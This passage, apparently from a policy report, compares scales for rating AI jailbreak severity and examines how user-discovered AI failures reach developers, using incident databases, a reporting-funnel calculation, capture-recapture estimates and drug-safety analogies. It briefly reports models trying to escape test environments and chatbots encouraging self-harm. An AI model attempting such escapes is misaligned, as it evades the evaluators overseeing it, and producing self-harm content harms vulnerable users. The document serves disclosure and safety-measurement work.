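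The method in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* handles rival models in nearly the opposite way. Its score rises with the share of companies and models affected, the range of subjects and the fidelity of the answers:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it works on seven of ten models, from three of five companies, and on two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. If it worked on only two models from one company, with everything else the same, it would score 5.2. A jailbreak that also works on competitors' models therefore gets a higher 0DIN score, but it can get a lower CJS level, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

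A developer that wants to know how much its own fix would protect the public can reasonably use Anthropic's comparison, but a coordinator deciding whether to alert the whole industry should care more about how many companies are exposed.

### Should a secret jailbreak score lower than a public one?

A public jailbreak is more urgent than one reported privately because anyone can use it immediately. If a trusted researcher has told only the developer, engineers may have time to build a careful fix that doesn't block many harmless requests.

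But the developer knows only that this finder has kept the method quiet. Someone else may have found it and be hiding it too, so a discoverability score of zero for a confidential report depends partly on something the developer can't observe. Before relying on that score, the developer should search its records for signs that other accounts are already using the method.

A method can also leak while engineers are working on a fix. At the weekly leak rate in Dana's example, a method that five people know has about a 40% chance of leaking within ten weeks. A developer that expects a fix to take that long should plan for the method possibly becoming public first.

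If a company paid according to severity, finders could also earn more by publishing a technique than by keeping it secret, because publication would raise the severity score. The company could avoid this by requiring secrecy and calculating the bounty as if the technique were public.

### Criticism and a second version

In El lado del mal, Chema Alonso welcomed the scale because many papers on jailbreaks measure success only on standard sets of forbidden prompts. A technique that works on 90% of those prompts may still give attackers nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, and rating it on the scale's four axes would show that.

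Resilient Cyber called the axes a solid foundation but warned against repeating the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies and government agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide what to repair first. According to Resilient Cyber, researchers found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach it. A newer system that predicts whether a flaw will be exploited within 30 days achieved the same protection with an eighth of the repair work.

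The CJS scale has the same gap. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's live systems. The jailbreak is far more dangerous on the agent. A developer often can't see what its customers have connected to a model, so customers would have to judge part of the danger themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

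Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies controlling a scale that rates their own products. It would prefer the work to happen in AIVSS, a broader project for scoring AI vulnerabilities at the security non-profit OWASP. The author is a founding member of that project, but so are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* was also wary of Anthropic's ambitions, but agreed with the company that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most.

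The scale would probably not have settled that dispute. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models had found the same flaws, so Anthropic could have scored the capability gain at zero. Officials worried about what the technique might do on harder code could have disputed that score, and neither side had the test needed to resolve the disagreement.

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm a connection. The framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and keeps the moving comparison. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as a version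 without safeguards.

The Forum changed how the scores combine. Simple addition lets high scores for convenience offset low scores for danger. Suppose every axis on Anthropic's scale ran from 0 to 4. A trick that gives attackers slight help with a couple of tasks, but takes only one line and is public, might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A method that gives experts a great deal of help with many kinds of attack, but takes skill to use and is secret, might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. In the Forum's version, capability gain limits how high or low the other scores can push the final rating, so the trick could not outrank the method so easily.

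The Forum also stresses that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that the developer should still deal with it under its ordinary policies. A busy team could easily read "informational" as permission to close the report. The framework is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

Both scales cover only cybersecurity. The father's report would score zero on either, since a wrong dose wouldn't help an attacker. FLARE-AI's form suits his case better, since it has separate questions about how severe a flaw is for one person and for society.

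## How much of what users discover reaches a team able to act, and how soon?

Nobody outside AI companies knows how many failures users find, what share they report, or how many of those reports reach a team that can act. Several organisations publish related figures, but most of those figures don't measure any of these.

### What the public figures count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though tougher criteria may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 were new. Seven criteria concern monitoring after release, including whether a company has a bug bounty, a disclosure policy and a safe harbour, and whether it publishes a summary of the main kinds of feedback it gets from users. A company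 could meet all seven without revealing how many reports it receives or how long it takes to fix a flaw.

The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and concluded that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. It also found that companies prioritise collecting feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists what a company could publish about user feedback: how people submit it, what the company receives, and how the company uses it.

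The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. Outside reviewers based the grades largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index can be used to check whether a reporting channel exists. For example, the institute credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, a broader scope than it listed for the company in mid-2025. However, the grades don't measure how many reports came through a channel.

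Researchers who report flaws also haven't measured how many reports reach a team able to act. Longpre and colleagues did not count lost reports. The closest thing to a response rate comes from Shen and colleagues, who got a reply from one of four developers in 2023.

The largest number in the news, tens of thousands of incidents, has little to do with users. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many. Her unnamed sources were counting cases in which a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to escape a test environment. The total includes failed attempts, and in some of the tests staff were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The cases came to light through the companies' own assessments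 and investigations, and Mills does not mention reports from users.

A total of that size is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. If a model misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 test runs, that alone would produce 20,000 incidents. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior". Six out of tens of thousands is not a meaningful disclosure rate, because one published instance may cover many events and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Some of the incidents happened in real use, where a user might have noticed them, but nobody has said how many.

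### What incident databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents come closer to counting what happens to ordinary people. The AI Incident Database, which is run by volunteers, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, when it held 9,218 incidents. The OECD monitor collects news articles automatically and sometimes records the same event more than once.

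Both databases depend on journalists. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles they have read about incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the database's incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that this kind of data over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. A wrong answer in Hungarian from a small company's chatbot would have little chance of being recorded.

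Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that must happen before a failure enters such a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it, and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Slow harms often go undetected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event anyone could report. Third parties, such as journalists, regulators or people bringing lawsuits, reported all 1,331 incidents, and none of the reports included a child's own account.

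Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, six of which concerned individual people. The researchers calculated their estimate from the approximate number of people using chatbots and from figures published by OpenAI. Those figures covered how often its models responded badly and the share of its weekly users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 0.15%.

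The two numbers measure different things, since most bad answers don't lead to an injury that a newspaper reports. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been more than 3,000 bad conversations for every entry. The database is also misleading about the trend. Its matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, because chatbot use grew faster than the number of bad answers. The most informative data came from a developer that examined its own traffic.

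### A calculation over the stages

Without real rates, an invented example can still show how losses add up between a failure and a usable report. Suppose half the users who meet a failure notice it, and 2% of those report it. Of the reports, 40% reach the right team, and half of these survive triage. The share of encounters that lead to a usable report is then:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2%

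If 1,000 people a day encounter the failure, the developer gets an average of two usable reports a day, and the expected wait for the first is half a day. If one person a day encounters it, the expected wait is 500 days. The table shows the effect of changing one rate while keeping the others the same.

| Change | Encounters that lead to a usable report | Expected wait at 1,000 encounters a day | Expected wait at one a day |
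|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 12 hours | 500 days |
| 5% of users notice the failure | 0.02% | 5 days | 5,000 days |
| 0.1% of those who notice report it | 0.01% | 10 days | 10,000 days |
| 20% of those who notice report it | 2% | About 1 hour | 50 days |
| Every report reaches the right team | 0.5% | 5 hours | 200 days |
| Every report that reaches the team survives triage | 0.4% | 6 hours | 250 days |

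The second row is closer to the dosing error, and the third uses roughly the rate at which Meta AI's messages receive a heart.

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of usable reports, but some have more room to rise than others. The developer would get ten times as many usable reports if every user noticed the failure, every report reached the right team and every report survived triage. Raising the reporting rate from 2% to 20% would have the same effect. But a developer can't make people report, and more reports could overload the reviewers and lower the share that survives triage. The developer has more direct control over routing, and sending every report to the right team would cut the wait by 60%.

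These waits are averages. With one encounter a day, there is a 37% chance that no usable report arrives within 500 days, and it takes about 1,500 days to reach a 95% chance of receiving one. Few models stay in service that long. If the developer replaced the model after six months, there would be only a 30% chance that a usable report had arrived by then, and the next model might have the same failure.

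On average, 500 people encounter the failure before the first usable report, whether that takes half a day or 500 days. This does little harm if the failure is a badly formatted table, but if it is a dangerous dose, many children may be hurt before the developer learns of it. Mass use is therefore a good way to find common, mild failures, but it is slow to reveal rare and severe ones.

Developers can learn of a severe failure sooner if the harm is obvious. Suppose a failure is so alarming that 90% of users notice it and 30% of those report it. With the same routing and triage, 5.4% of encounters lead to a usable report, so the developer should hear of it after about 19 encounters. But when users want the harmful output, such as working malware, the reporting rate may be close to zero however many people use the product.

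Users also differ in how much they report. Suppose one user in a hundred is a nurse who spots every wrong dose and reports half of them, while everyone else notices 10% of wrong doses and reports 1% of those they notice. The nurses would send about five of every six reports. If they moved to a rival's chatbot, the developer would lose most of its reports of wrong doses but only 1% of its users.

Users keep encountering a failure after a usable report, until the developer fixes it. If 500 people encounter a failure before the first report and the fix then takes 30 days, the number affected during the repair depends on how common the failure is. When 1,000 people a day encounter it, another 30,000 are affected during the repair, and faster fixes would help most of them. When one person a day encounters it, only about 30 are affected in that time, so the developer would protect more people by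 finding the failure sooner.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A developer with two lists of flaws from separate channels can estimate how many flaws neither channel has found. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches 40 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 30 fish, 12 of them marked. Her second catch included 30% of the marked fish (12 of 40). If those 30 fish are also 30% of all the fish in the pond, it holds about 100.

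The same arithmetic works for flaws. If one channel finds 40, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Known flaws = 40 + 30 − 12 = 58

About 42 flaws would remain unfound. This figure is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 140.

The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, so that a flaw on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Social media posts break this assumption. Suppose the first channel is public posts and the second is the developer's report form. Eight people each read about a different flaw online and report it through the form, which had not received any of the eight before. The form's list grows from 30 to 38 and the overlap from 12 to 20. The estimated total falls to 40 × 38 ÷ 20 = 76, and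 the estimated number of unfound flaws falls from 42 to 18, although nobody has found anything new.

The same error occurs when some flaws are easier to find than others, even if the finders never communicate. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each channel finds 60% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each list then has 32 flaws, and about 18 appear on both. The developer would estimate 57 flaws in total, only slightly more than the 50 easy ones. A failure that neither channel could detect, such as one that appears only in conversations nobody reports or monitors, has no effect on the estimate.

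Some bounty rules inflate the estimate instead. A finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement can't also post the flaw online, so the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance. If it fell from 12 to six, the estimate would double to 200. The estimate also rises when reviewers miss duplicates, which can easily happen with jailbreaks.

Applying this method to the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would give too low an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues say the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An incident that makes the news can enter both, while one that no journalist covers will probably enter neither, so the result would mostly estimate the number of newsworthy incidents. A developer could choose better pairs of lists from its own records, such as thumbs-down reports paired with flaws found by reviewers who read a random sample of conversations without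 seeing the ratings.

### What drug safety can and can't tell us

Medicine has a similar reporting problem, and researchers have measured it. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, or adverse drug reactions (ADRs), to a national authority or the manufacturer. Researchers estimate how many go unreported by comparing these voluntary reports with a study in which staff actively look for reactions. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for two eye medicines. It calculates the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses from each source, so that a widely sold drug doesn't look more dangerous just because more people took it.

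Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canadian researchers found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away, over a six-year period. Doctors or others had reported only 4% of them to the national monitoring programme.

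Some hospitals report a much larger share of drug reactions. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, 71.6% of cases were reported, as were 47.5% in a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The overall rate is also less certain than the 94% figure suggests. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported.

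In the invented calculation, half the users notice a failure and 2% of those report it, so 1% of encounters lead to a report of any kind. The 6% rate for drug reactions is higher, but medicine has trained professionals who know what a reaction looks like and where to report it. Reporting is easier for a chatbot user, though, who can press a button, while a doctor has to fill in a form. The drug figures show that heavy under-reporting is possible even for serious harm and in an established system, but we can't use them to work out the rate for AI.

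The comparison with drug side effects fails in other ways too. A drug's ingredients stay the same for years, so old reports remain useful, but a developer may change its model several times before anyone investigates a complaint. Doctors have agreed criteria for diagnosing toxic epidermal necrolysis, while reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer was sycophantic. Unlike patients, some users deliberately seek out failures and hope that nobody will fix them.

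Drug regulators pool their reports, an advantage AI developers lack. European authorities collect them in a shared database called EudraVigilance. If 500 patients across Europe had the same rare reaction and 6% of cases were reported, the database would receive 30 reports, probably enough to prompt an investigation. If 500 people, split evenly among five companies' chatbots, met the same flaw and reported it at the same rate, each company might receive six reports and see no pattern.

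Developers often have a record of the conversation in which a failure happened, whereas a drug company can't go back and watch a patient take a tablet. A developer could have reviewers look for failures in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, then check how many of those failures users had reported. If the reviewers found 200 failures and users had reported three of them, the reporting rate would be 1.5%. Privacy rules would limit such a study, and the reviewers would miss any harm that happened after the conversation ended. But the study would measure the reporting rate, which is the least certain number in the calculation, and the company could publish the result without revealing users' messages.

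Even a good count of reports would need careful interpretation. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, based on 20,854 German reports, explains that media attention, new laws and the newness of a drug can change how much people report, and that nobody can separate these effects. In EudraVigilance, reports of non-serious reactions from people outside the health professions seem to account for most of the increase after a change in the law. Similarly, if an AI developer made its report form easier to find, the number of reports could double without any change in the model's safety, and most of the extra reports might be about minor problems.

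### The channels compared

Nobody has measured the five channels side by side, so the coverage and noise entries below are judgements. The delays come from individual cases and are measured from different starting events, so they show what has happened in each channel but not which channel is fastest.

| Channel | Coverage | Noise | Delay | Evidence in a typical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-product feedback | Any failure that a user notices and dislikes | High | About two days from the end of the GPT-4o rollout to the first mitigation | Often the whole conversation, with little explanation |
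| Social media | Failures that are striking or affect many people | High | 4 to 34 days live for six faults in Claude and Claude Code | A screenshot or a description, often without the full conversation |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that the rules name, from finders who accept the terms | Moderate in invited programmes, high in open ones | First replies within hours or days in some programmes, with few published fix times | Steps to reproduce the flaw |
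| Coordinated disclosure | Whatever researchers choose to study, including flaws shared by several developers | Low | 11 days at most to close the fault in Irregular's tests | A detailed account, sometimes with failure rates |
| Abuse reports | Harm to people who may never have used the product | Unknown | 11 days from the launch of Grok's photo-editing feature to its first restriction | Good evidence of harm, but rarely the prompt or the model's version |
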